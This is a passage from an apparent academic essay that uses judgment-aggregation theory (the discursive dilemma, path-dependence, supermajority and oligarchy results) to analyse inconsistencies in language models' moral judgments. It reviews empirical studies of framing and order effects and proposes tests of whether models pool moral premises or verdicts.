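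This breaches neutrality, and also independence, because opinions about other statements help to decide Q. The breach is less clear if the essays are the voters, because 94 authors then abstained on Q, and List and Pettit assume that nobody abstains. The borrowing is not unreasonable, since a vote of four to two is weak evidence of what 100 people think. But it means the theorem describes a model best on questions that many people have written about. Betz and Richardson's small models likewise matched the vote ratios much less closely where many authors gave no opinion.

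Training data also covers some ways of telling a story better than others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) point out in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that a chatty first-person account and a formal third-person one can contain the same moral facts but resemble very different amounts of training text. They cite earlier work in which models performed better on more probable inputs. Unlike arithmetic problems, moral questions have no agreed answers that would show which response is an error, so when a model judges the two versions differently, it is hard to say which version brings out its real judgment.

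### Two sentences for one statement

In the theorem, two sentences with the same meaning express one proposition with one set of supporters, but a model receives only sentences. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Someone who answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?", but models often give the same answer to both.

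Huang separated several causes by varying the verb, the order of the printed options and their labels. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on an ordinary flipped question, but with neutral labels such as A and B it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever the question proposed.

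A pull towards yes need not breach systematicity. A model that answers yes to any statement with more than 30% support applies the same rule to every statement, and its answer depends only on that statement's support. It answers yes when asked whether the lie is permissible, because 34% of the authors think so, and also when asked whether the lie is impermissible, so its answers are inconsistent. A pull towards no works like a threshold of 70%, under which the model accepts neither statement and leaves its answers incomplete. A pull towards the last option does breach systematicity, because an option's place on the page has nothing to do with who supports it.

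Models seem to have steadier views than their yes-or-no answers suggest. When Huang asked for ratings on a scale, the models' answers to equivalent versions of a question differed by only 0.10 to 0.21. These ratings also agreed well with decisions the models wrote in their own words (median correlation 0.87).

### How much rewording changes a verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the largest test of how rewording everyday moral conflicts affects models' judgments. They collected 2,939 dilemmas posted to Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum in early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways without changing the underlying conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then gave verdicts on the dilemmas, blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asking for more information. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and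 judged that all preserved the conflict.

A verdict counts as flipped if it differs from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. Some flips will occur by chance because the models answer partly at random, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva also measured how often the three runs disagreed.

| | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|
| Three runs on the same text disagree | 8.3% |
| Flips after a trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
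| Flips after a persuasive addition, such as "most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Flips after a change to a neutral first-person or third-person narration | 24.3% |

They conclude that trivial edits flip verdicts no more often than chance. This is probably a little too generous to the models. If a model wavers between two verdicts, three runs will disagree with each other 1.5 to 3 times as often as a fourth run will depart from their majority. The 7.5% of verdicts that trivial edits flipped should therefore be compared with a chance rate of between 3% and 6%. For GPT-4.1, the most stable of the four models, trivial edits flipped 7.3% of verdicts, while its three runs disagreed only 3.9% of the time. Trivial edits seem to have a small real effect, and changing the narration has a large one.

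Verdicts flipped more often when a model's repeated answers to the original post already varied. In one such case, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend for choosing caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three blamed him.

Changing the narration may change more than the wording, though. A first-person account comes from an interested party, so a careful judge might discount it. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge, even a faithful rewrite can alter how deliberate an act seems.

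Changing the instructions is a cleaner test, because the story stays the same. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message developers use to set up the model, changed 22.5% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Dropping the fixed categories and letting the model respond freely changed 55%, and the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

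Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that the protocol matters more than the wording of the story, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The sample for the protocol tests had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, by far the most stable kind. The 55% also includes some measurement error, since another model sorted the free-form answers into categories and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of them. But the drop in blame is too large for this error to explain. Models designed to reason at length were not much steadier, with 19.4% of their verdicts flipping on the same sample.

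### Which questions count as basic

Rewording can also matter when every answer is perfectly reliable, if someone draws further conclusions from the answers. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, illustrate this with Germany's 1991 debate about moving its parliament and government from Bonn to Berlin. In their simplified version, a committee of three decides. One member wants both to move, another only the parliament, and the third only the government.

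If they vote on each institution, both proposals pass by two to one, so both institutions move. But the committee could just as well vote on whether the parliament should move and whether the two institutions should be in the same city. The parliament's move passes by two to one, but the same-city proposal fails by two to one because only the first member wants it, so the parliament moves and the government stays. If they vote on the government's move and the same-city proposal, the government moves and the parliament stays. Any two of the three questions settle where both institutions go, but the same opinions produce a different result for each pair.

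The lying example works the same way. Let E be the statement that P and Q are both true or both false. Only the 34 authors who accept both premises accept E. Someone who asks about P and Q gets two yeses and infers that the lie is permissible. Someone who asks about P and E gets a yes and a no, infers that Q is false, and concludes that the lie is wrong.

Cariani and colleagues call a rule *translation invariant* if translating everyone's judgments into another set of basic questions and then aggregating them gives the same result as aggregating first and then translating. They prove that, when there are enough independent statements (seven are enough for 100 people), such a rule must always adopt the complete position of some voter. Suppose it returned a position that nobody held. Some translation would swap this position with another that nobody held and leave every other position alone.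 The voters' judgments would be unchanged, so the rule would return the same position, but translation invariance would require the other one.

This condition conflicts with anonymity. If all 100 people hold different positions, a translation can turn any position into any other, so the rule can't choose a position by its content and has to choose by who holds it. The natural compromise is to give up completeness by adopting the most common complete position and leaving the matter undecided if there is a tie. For the 100 authors, that rule accepts P, Q and C because the 34 permitters are the largest group, although 66 people reject C.

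Drawing one author at random for a whole conversation also passes the test, because an outlook's chance of selection doesn't depend on which questions are used to express it. Asking a model separate questions and reasoning from its answers fails the test.

Cariani and colleagues defend translation invariance only for groups with no good reason to treat some questions as basic. Moral arguments often provide such a reason. For example, the fact that the murderer has no right to the truth is a reason for lying to him, but it is hard to see how "P and Q stand or fall together" could be a reason for anything. However, people disagree about which moral reasons are basic, and a user's questions needn't match anyone's list of them.

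### Earlier answers that bind later ones

The model's answers in separate conversations don't affect each other, but within one conversation its earlier answers are part of the text it continues. The closest counterpart in the theory is a rule from List's *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (working paper 2002, journal version 2004). Under this rule, a group takes the statements one at a time. If the statements it has already accepted settle the next one, it accepts what follows from them. Otherwise it follows the majority.

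If the 100 authors vote on P first, it passes with 67 votes. P alone doesn't settle Q, so they vote on Q, which also passes with 67. P and Q together entail C, so the group accepts C, although 66 of its members reject it.

If the members vote on C first, it fails, with 66 against. Rejecting C doesn't settle P, so they vote on P next, and it passes. But if P is true and C is false, then Q must be false, so the group rejects Q, although 67 members accept it. Both sets of answers are consistent, but only one permits the lie.

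This is called *path-dependence*. List proves that whether a statement is accepted can depend on the order of the questions exactly when the majority judgments contain one consistent set of statements that implies it and another that implies its negation. A chairman can then get either result by putting the set that implies it first. Otherwise, earlier answers never force the group to go against a later majority. In the lying example, the two sets are P and Q, which together imply C, and the majority's direct judgment that not-C.

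A language model isn't bound by logic in this way. It conditions on its earlier answers, so it gives more weight to authors who would have given them. The table compares List's rule with an ideal model that has learned the views of all 100 authors and always gives its most likely answer.

| Order of questions | List's rule: P, Q, C | Ideal model: P, Q, C |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, C | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
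| Q, P, C | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| P, C, Q | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Q, C, P | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| C, P, Q | yes, no, no | P and Q differ, C no |
| C, Q, P | no, yes, no | P and Q differ, C no |

List's rule and the model differ when C comes second. After a yes to P, List's rule still counts all 100 votes on C. The model has in effect dropped the 33 authors who reject P, and 34 of the remaining 67 accept C, so it answers yes. When C comes first, the model is left with the 66 authors who reject it. They are evenly split on P, so its next answer is a toss-up and the one after that is the opposite. The ideal model therefore permits the lie if it starts with a premise but forbids it if it starts with the verdict.

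### Chance and path-dependence

An ideal model that samples its answers according to their probabilities permits the lie 34% of the time, whatever the order of the questions, because it behaves as if it had drawn a single author. Two conversations with it would reach different verdicts 45% of the time, whether the questions came in the same order or in different orders. Detecting path-dependence therefore requires repeating each order many times and comparing how often the model permits the lie.

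Most models fall between these extremes, because developers use a setting called temperature to make likely answers even more likely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva set it to 0.4, which raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales the results so that they add to 1. With that setting, the ideal model would permit the lie 44% of the time if the questions came in the order P, Q, C, but only 16% if C came first. So path-dependence can arise from the way a model chooses its answers, even if what it learned is coherent.

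No published test appears to present linked moral statements to models in different orders. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) and similar studies vary the order of the options within a question. When *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reversed the two possible actions in its moral dilemmas, GPT-4o's judgments hardly changed, but LLaMA-4-Maverick's changed more. People's moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* treats as unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

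The best evidence that earlier answers affect later ones comes from mostly non-moral questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong wrote in yes or no as the first answer, instead of letting the model choose, and measured how much this changed the probability of a yes to the second question. Because Armstrong measured the probabilities directly, random sampling can't explain the result.

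The earlier answer did change the later one. Much of the effect came from a single pattern of internal activity that was the same across topics, and removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect in any model. This looks more like a general response to having said yes or no than like working out what a particular answer implies. Changing only the system prompt made one small model, which had tended to repeat its earlier answer, tend to reverse it. A model's later answers may therefore depend on its earlier ones without being consistent with them, which cannot happen under List's rule.

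### Whether path-dependence is a defect

Order can matter even within one person's thinking. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use the same model to explain an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. People chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as one that would "save" 200 people, 72% chose it, but when it was described as one under which 400 would "die", 78% chose the gamble. Gold and List suggest that "save" leads people to think first that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved, while "die" leads them to think first that it is unacceptable to condemn anyone to certain death. Each thought settles the choice before the other comes up. On this account, wording affects the choice by changing the order of thoughts, and it can do so only if the person's initial inclinations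 conflict.

A fixed order is easy to defend when earlier questions deserve priority. List's review gives the example of constitutional principles, which constrain ordinary laws. Courts follow precedent, and governments that break commitments lose credibility. In these cases, the latest vote should not override earlier decisions.

In other cases the order is an accident, and the result can be absurd. List imagines three ministers who each support a different two of three spending increases, on education, health and defence. They all oppose a tax rise but agree that paying for all three increases would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise and then have to turn down the last spending proposal. If they vote on taxes last, every increase has already passed by two to one, committing them to a tax rise that none of them wants. Whoever sets the agenda can choose between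 these results, and a minister who foresees the order may gain by voting insincerely.

The order of questions in a chat is usually accidental too. A user who mentions the murderer's forfeited rights first has given no reason to rank those rights above the verdict. Someone who wants permission to lie can get it by starting with the premises, without saying anything false or adding any argument. So path-dependence seems a defect in an adviser, even though the answers in any one conversation may be consistent. It is also harder to notice than an open contradiction, because each user sees only one order.

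## Contradiction, silence and repair

List and Pettit require a group's judgments to be complete, consistent and deductively closed, and a model's answers can fail to meet each requirement. If the model gives no verdict on whether you may lie to the murderer, its answers are incomplete. If it agrees in one conversation that the lie is permissible and in another that it is impermissible, its answers are inconsistent. If it accepts P (the murderer has no right to the truth) and Q (the lie would prevent a serious wrong) but does not accept C (the lie is permissible), its answers are not deductively closed.

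Pooling can explain the failure of closure but not the direct contradiction. Of the 100 authors in the lying example, 34 call the lie permissible and 66 call it impermissible, so a model that followed the majority would reject the statement that the lie is permissible and accept the statement that it is impermissible. Models contradict themselves in this way because of the biases towards particular words, positions and verdicts that Huang measured. Evidence of pooling therefore has to come from sets of linked questions. The models' decisions were clearer when Huang had them answer in their own words and had other models record which course they had chosen. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both had scored, and they never recorded opposite choices.

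### Contradictions within one moral outlook

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models contradict themselves when every question reflects the same moral theory. They used four scenarios:

- You tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store.
- You run a library system and must choose between expanding busy branches and supporting small ones.
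- You run a hospital and pay for the care of ten dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year.
- You must decide whether to dismiss an employee who has repeatedly broken the rules but is sorry.

For each scenario, they wrote three questions in the spirit of each of three ethical theories: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences; and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. They put all 36 questions to three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2). Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated the answers into formal logic. For each set of three questions, the researchers compared each model's answers in pairs. The table gives the number of conflicting pairs out of nine, three for each model.

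| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital budget | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing an employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All four (of 36) | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%, which is the seven pairs out of nine in the top left cell. Overall, 19 of the 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. (Their printed averages of 22% for utilitarianism and 13.75% for virtue ethics are higher than the 19% and 8% that the individual results give.)

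Some of these conflicts are not contradictions in List and Pettit's sense. In one answer about the mother with dementia, Llama wrote that the rightness of the choice depends on motives and consequences. In another, it wrote that one has to weigh honesty against harm and consider the long term. Nokhiz and colleagues counted these answers as conflicting because the conditions differ in meaning, but one person could accept both. In the library case, Llama called spreading money across the small branches "morally justifiable", and the translation into logic turned this into an obligation. Without that change, the answer would have been compatible with Llama's other one, that favouring the busy branches might also be justified.

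The questions also ask about different acts, one about lying and the other about honesty. One describes lying to the mother as a breach of the universal duty to tell the truth. The other describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Each then asks whether "this" is morally correct. Llama's answers opposed the framing both times, defending the lie when the question condemned it and raising worries about deception when the question condemned honesty. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that changes in framing caused the conflicts. That is a simpler explanation than pooling, which would produce contradictions between linked answers even if every question were neutral and every answer stable.

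A gap between principles and cases looks more like a result of pooling, though it could also come from individuals. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues found that models' judgments on concrete cases didn't always match the abstract principles they endorsed. Majorities can produce such a gap, as in the earlier example of the principle that lying is always wrong. But individual people also say that lying is always wrong and then excuse a lie, and a model trained on their writing could pick up the inconsistency without any aggregation.

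### Wrongs that cannot be ranked

*Do large language models rank moral values?* is a better test of pooling because its questions are logically connected. The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, loyalty or sanctity. A consistent person can't judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation, for a total of 60 sets. The researchers read the probability of each choice directly from the model, so random sampling did not affect the results.

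| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking matches the model's likelier choice on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking matches, with a probability of at least 90% on every pair | 8 |
| The probabilities could come from drawing one of several rankings at random | 13 |

Suppose that every author has a consistent ranking and that the model gives each choice a probability equal to the share of authors who would make it. The model's choices should then pass the random-draw test, because drawing an author at random would give the same probabilities. A set that fails the single-ranking test but passes the random-draw test is therefore a sign of pooling. Condorcet's three voters fit this pattern, because their two-to-one majorities form a cycle but a random draw among the three voters reproduces them. Judging by the totals for each model, at most eight of the 60 sets can fit this pattern,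 so at least 16 of the 24 sets that no single ranking matched don't look like a simple pool of consistent rankings.

Later training could have hidden the pool. If it raised each of Condorcet's two-thirds majorities to 85%, the circle would remain, but the set would fail the random-draw test. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so their probabilities under a random draw can add up to at most 2, and these add up to 2.55.

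However, neither pooling nor exaggeration explains why the models were sensitive to the order of the two descriptions. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok moved violations of physical care from the worst of the seven wrongs to sixth. Most of the disorder therefore seems to come from how the models respond to the layout of a question.

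Averaging hid this disorder. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 probabilities for each pair, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the random-draw test, and their rankings were nearly identical. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of those from the individual sets. This reverses the discursive dilemma, because averaging unstable answers produced a consistent view that the model had never expressed.

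Only Llama 4's averages still formed cycles, and they also failed the random-draw test. The researchers took the probabilities before the models did any reasoning, and they note that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can elaborate first.

### Silence

A model can also avoid contradiction by not taking a position. It can refuse to answer, or it can say that the matter is complex and depends on the circumstances, as Llama did in many of its answers to Nokhiz and colleagues. Yes-or-no tests can't detect this kind of silence, because they force a choice. Huang's test allowed free answers and had separate categories for refusals and for answers with no clear commitment.

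The theory has its own version of hedging, in which a group takes a position only when enough of its members agree. List and Pettit give a threshold that always prevents contradictions. If there are k questions, counting a statement and its negation as one, the group accepts a statement only when more than (k−1)/k of its members do. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted statement. Since the group accepts at most k statements, the members who reject at least one of them must be fewer than the whole group. So at least one member accepts everything the group accepts, and since that member is consistent, so is the group.

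With the three questions in the lying example, this is the two-thirds rule described earlier. It accepts P and Q and leaves the verdict open because not-C is one vote short. Not-C could not have passed alongside them, because at least 34 people are in both the group of 67 who accept P and the group of 67 who accept Q, and everyone in both groups accepts C.

The threshold depends on how the questions are connected. In *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone* (Dietrich and List, 2007), k is the number of statements in the largest minimally inconsistent set, so 100 questions whose answers conflict only in groups of three need a threshold only a little over two-thirds. Rankings need a higher threshold because a cycle can include every option. With seven kinds of wrong, it is six-sevenths, or about 86%. In the ranking experiment, a model that answered only when it gave a choice a probability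 of at least 90% would have ranked all seven wrongs consistently in only eight of the 60 sets.

The group of 100 authors could settle the verdict by accepting whatever its other judgments imply. It would then permit the lie, although only 34 people hold that verdict, and would not accept not-C, which has 66 supporters. List and Pettit point out that this method gives up systematicity.

A hedging chatbot could reach the same result. Suppose it accepts the two premises in separate conversations and declines to judge the lie in a third. If a user then states both premises together, the chatbot may answer that the lie is permissible, since even Betz and Richardson's small models usually drew a conclusion once the text contained its premises.

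It isn't clear that models hedge more when the people whose writing they learned from disagree. In Russo and colleagues' comparison with Reddit, the GPT models often gave mostly the same judgment on the most divisive dilemmas, although the test asked for a judgment and so left little room for hedging. Developers can also train a model to avoid a topic, whatever the writers of its training text think about it. Treating hedging as a supermajority rule would require showing that models hedge more often when opinion is closely divided.

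### Oligarchies

Under a supermajority rule, a group may fail to accept what follows from its own judgments. An alternative is a rule that leaves some questions undecided but still requires the group to accept everything its judgments imply. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued in 2006 that completeness, the requirement that the group decide every question, was unnatural and that the impossibility results depended on it. He also proved the first theorem about rules without this requirement, but the result was discouraging. *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (Dietrich and List, 2006) reports that he showed that, under certain conditions, any such rule that is consistent and closed under implication gives some subgroup the power to bind the whole group to whatever all the subgroup's members accept.

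Gärdenfors assumed an infinite agenda. Dietrich and List strengthened his result and extended it to small agendas such as the lying example. They require the group's judgments to be closed, but not necessarily complete or consistent. They also assume universal domain and systematicity, and that the group adopts any judgment set that all its members share. Only oligarchies, which accept exactly what some fixed subgroup agrees on, satisfy these conditions.

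The earlier proof that a group without anonymity ends up with a dictator explains why. Most of its steps need only closure, and they show that the people who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition themselves. Only the last step, which reduces this overlap to one person, needs completeness, because it assumes that either that person or everyone else must win. If the group may stay silent, neither has to win, so the overlap can contain many people, each of whom can veto any judgment.

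Who belongs to the oligarchy makes a large difference to the 100 authors:

- If it consists of one person who accepts both premises and one who accepts only P, the group accepts P and has no view on Q or C.
- If it consists of one person who accepts only P and one who accepts only Q, the group forbids the lie but has no view on either premise.
- If it includes everyone, which is the only option that satisfies anonymity, the group has no view on P, Q or C.

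Dokow and Holzman proved a general version of this pattern in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions* (2010). If an agenda's features lead to dictatorship when the group must answer every question, they lead to oligarchy when it may abstain. A model that treated all its authors alike, settled every statement in the same way and respected deductive closure could therefore endorse only what every author endorsed. If it were trained on a large body of text, it would be silent on every disputed moral question. Models do answer many such questions, so they must fail at least one of these conditions.

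Supermajority rules, which also give up closure, satisfy all the usual conditions on a rule. In their 2007 paper, Dietrich and List add a further condition, that the rule have no bias for or against accepting a statement. Suppose that 60 people accept P and 40 don't, and that in another profile they swap sides. An unbiased rule accepts P in exactly one of the two cases. The two-thirds rule accepts it in neither, so it is biased against acceptance. Dietrich and List prove that on agendas like this one, any unbiased rule that always gives consistent judgments, even when members leave some questions open, is a dictatorship. The supermajority rule therefore avoids contradiction only because of its bias.

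### Repair

A group that notices a conflict can change its mind. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it must either cut spending elsewhere or revise an earlier promise. The party can see the conflict because its promises are on record. A model usually has no record of what it told other users, so any repair has to happen within a conversation, by reasoning about the linked questions together, or in further training. But Huang found that asking models to reason changed the pulls on their yes-or-no answers more than it removed them, although all the pulls were small in Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting.

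In the lying example, the majorities accept P, Q and not-C, which are inconsistent, so any repair that answers all three questions has to overrule at least one majority. The table lists the consistent positions, and its last column shows how many of the 300 individual judgments on P, Q and C differ from each one.

| Position | Authors who hold it | Majority it overrules | Judgments it goes against |
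|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, C | 34 | 66 on C | 132 |
| P, not-Q, not-C | 33 | 67 on Q | 134 |
| not-P, Q, not-C | 33 | 67 on P | 134 |
| not-P, not-Q, not-C | 0 | 67 on P and 67 on Q | 168 |

Permitting the lie goes against the fewest judgments, but only by two. If just one author who accepts both premises came to reject Q, and so C, "P, not-Q, not-C" would go against 132 judgments and "P, Q, C" against 134, and the best repair would forbid the lie. A developer who used this measure would at least have a reason for the choice. In Betz and Richardson's self-training experiment, by contrast, the models became more consistent and moved away from the vote ratios without anyone deciding which majorities to override.

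The authors' views on the verdict aren't enough to determine the repaired verdict. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* (2005) that a rational group's judgment on a statement can't generally be a function of its members' judgments on that statement, and must instead depend on their judgments on many statements taken together.

The premise-based rule permits the lie for the original 100 authors. Suppose that the 66 people who reject C come to reject both premises instead of just one. The same 34 people still accept the lie, but P and Q now have only 34 supporters each, so the group forbids it. Philosophers would say that the group's judgments still *supervene* on its members' judgments, meaning that the group's can't change unless some member's do, though the members may have changed their judgments on a different question.

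### Whether a repaired model speaks for its authors

A model can still have a claim to represent the authors after it overrules a majority of them. The unrepaired answers have a weak claim themselves, since none of the 100 authors holds all of them, whereas 34 hold P, Q and C. They also break the link between the premises and the verdict, which every author accepts. People are used to being represented by bodies that reach a verdict from votes on the separate issues. When a court does this, the ruling is still the court's, even if most of the judges would have decided the case differently.

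Agreement on the link doesn't determine which majority should give way. If the group permits the lie because both premises passed, someone who accepts only P could reasonably reply that it should have rejected Q instead. The margin of two judgments in 300 is a poor reason to prefer one repair to another. In practice, the people who train the model make the choice, perhaps without knowing it. The members of List and Pettit's groups can often choose their own procedure, and even a company's shareholders can revolt against its directors, but people whose writing ends up in training data can do neither.

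Supervenience is too weak a requirement to answer this objection. A rule that always adopted the least popular consistent position would depend on people's judgments just as completely as the premise-based rule does, but nobody would say it represented them. To represent people, a model has to respond to their views in a way they could accept as fair.

A repair may also need to share people's reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that people and models choose for their judgments, and finds that the two can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about why. In its questions about duties, human annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant" (37.9%), often because they were judging whether an excuse was relevant to the duty. Frontier and open models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% and 55.8%). A repair could therefore match most people's verdicts but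 rest on reasons that few of them would give.

A repaired model is easier to defend if it also tells users about the disagreement. Its answer could give its own view that the lie is permissible, then add that most writers accept each of the two premises behind that view and that most nevertheless reject the lie. The model could report all three majorities consistently, because statements about how many people hold each view can't contradict one another the way the majority views do. Accurate reporting would require information about how writers' opinions divide, and preference training can push the model's own probabilities far from those shares.

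## Whether a model pools moral premises or moral verdicts

Making the majority's answers in the lying example consistent means overruling either the verdict or one of the premises. Training may already favor one of these options, because some training material includes people's views on the considerations in a case and some includes only their conclusions.

For the 100 authors, a premise-based model would answer yes to P (the murderer has no right to the truth), yes to Q (the lie would prevent a serious wrong) and yes to C (lying is permissible). A verdict-based model would answer no to C, and would either give no answer on the premises or reject P, Q or both to fit the verdict. Statement-by-statement pooling gives yes to P and Q and no to C.

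It takes all three questions to tell these models apart. A model that answers no on C could be verdict-based or could pool statement by statement, and a model that answers yes on each premise could be premise-based or could pool statement by statement. The majorities must also conflict in the case tested, because if 80 of 100 authors accepted both premises, all three kinds of model would permit the lie.

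### A test with survey data

A researcher could start by surveying several hundred people about a large set of new moral cases. For each case, they would say whether they accept two premises, the rule linking the premises to the verdict, and the verdict itself. The researcher would then pick out cases with results like these, where P and Q are a case's premises and C is its verdict.

| Case | Accept P | Accept Q | Accept C | Premise-based answer on C | Verdict-based answer on C |
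|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a lie | 67% | 67% | 34% | yes | no |
| Breaking a promise | 67% | 67% | 67% | yes | yes |
| Leaking a secret | 34% | 34% | 34% | no | no |

The lie and the broken promise have the same support for their premises and differ only in support for the verdict, so a model that forbids the lie but permits breaking the promise is following verdicts. The lie and the leak have the same support for the verdict and differ only in support for the premises, so a model that permits the lie but forbids the leak is following premises. Comparing cases this way also removes some of the biases that Huang measured. A general bias towards "no" would lower the model's support for all three acts, but it wouldn't explain why it treats two of them differently.

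The model's probabilities would be more informative than its yes-or-no answers. For the lie, the model should give C a probability of about 34% if it follows support for the verdict, about 45% if it multiplies the support for the two premises as though they were independent, and close to 100% if it treats each majority view as settled. A bias in wording could hide the 11-point gap between the first two, so the researcher would need many cases. In List's estimate, one division of opinion in eight produces conflicting majorities. If opinions on real cases were spread as evenly as in that estimate, a survey of 200 cases would yield about 25 like the lie.

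A training experiment would give stronger evidence, because the researcher would know exactly what the model had learned from. Betz and Richardson did this with invented authors who ranked tennis players. In a moral version, 100 invented authors could write about new cases in ordinary language, and the researcher could train separate copies of a pretrained model on different versions of their texts.

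| What each text contains | What an ideal learner could find out |
|---|---|
| A verdict only | 34% accept C |
| A view on one premise only | 67% accept P and 67% accept Q |
| Both premises and the verdict | 34% accept P, Q and C, 33% accept only P, and 33% accept only Q |

A copy trained only on verdicts would have to get its views on the premises from its earlier training. A copy trained only on isolated premises would have to estimate how far the two groups of supporters overlap. If the copy trained on premises permitted the lie and the copy trained on verdicts forbade it, the form of the training text would have determined which rule the model resembled.

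### What could mislead the researcher

A model that answers yes to both premises and no to the verdict may not be pooling at all. It may reject the link between the premises and the verdict, or it may give weight to something the survey left out, such as the harm that lying does to the liar. Asking the model about the link can test the first possibility. The second is harder to rule out because nobody can list every consideration that might outweigh P and Q.

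Survey respondents are also not the people who wrote the training text. Suppose 34% of respondents permit the lie but 60% of writers do. A model that followed the writers' verdicts would answer yes to C, and if it also accepted the premises, it would look premise-based. Using invented authors avoids this problem, though the model's answers would still reflect opinions from its pretraining.

People's views on the premises may depend on their verdict. Someone who is already sure that the lie is wrong may look for a reason and decide that it wouldn't work. Votes on Q would then partly reflect people's views on C. The researcher could check by asking half the respondents about the premises first and the other half about the verdict first, and comparing the results.

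Because a model's answers can depend on the order in which it gives them (path-dependence), the same model may look premise-based if it explains before deciding and verdict-based if it decides first. Testers should therefore ask about premises and verdicts in separate conversations and request short answers. They should then repeat the questions and let the model reason first, to show how much reasoning changes its answers.

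Developers can also settle a verdict directly in post-training. A model that has learned a rule against helping people deceive one another may forbid the lie regardless of what anyone thinks about P, Q or C. Testing the model before and after post-training would show whether this had happened. The tests should also use new cases, because the training data will include many discussions of Kant's murderer and the model may repeat the textbook answer.

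### Which level each training method works on

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained Delphi, the model that condemned all three options in the case of the cat and the dog, on about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Most were short verdicts, such as that an act is rude or acceptable. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that systems like Delphi model common moral intuitions well but lack the competence that moral reasoning requires. They compare such systems to one that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions, and so reproduces common mistakes such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

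The verdict-based rule avoids contradiction only if the verdicts aren't linked to one another, as Delphi's answers about the animals also show.

Preference training also works mainly on verdicts, in that raters judge whole answers and the reward model turns their choices into scores. If an answer permits the lie for a bad reason, a rater who agrees with the conclusion but not the reason must express both opinions in a single choice. Raters can reward good reasoning, but the method doesn't record why they chose an answer.

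Training with a written constitution introduces moral premises. In the method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices train the reward model. As in ordinary preference training, the reward model learns from verdicts on complete answers, but here a principle helps determine each verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* says this method moves closer to explicit moral supervision, but notes that researchers still evaluate the results mainly by which behaviour people prefer.

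A constitution written by a few employees doesn't pool many people's premises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project instead had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model to follow. This comes close to the premise-based rule, because the public votes on general principles and the model draws the conclusions. But principles such as "be honest" and "protect people from harm" don't settle whether this murderer has a right to the truth, and separate votes on them don't determine which should take priority when they conflict.

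OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, trains a model to recall the text of a written specification and reason about which parts apply before it answers. This puts premises before verdicts each time the model responds. For the ideal model of the 100 authors, that order alone would change the answer from no to yes. But a specification can also include verdicts, such as a list of requests to refuse, which would leave the model nothing to infer.

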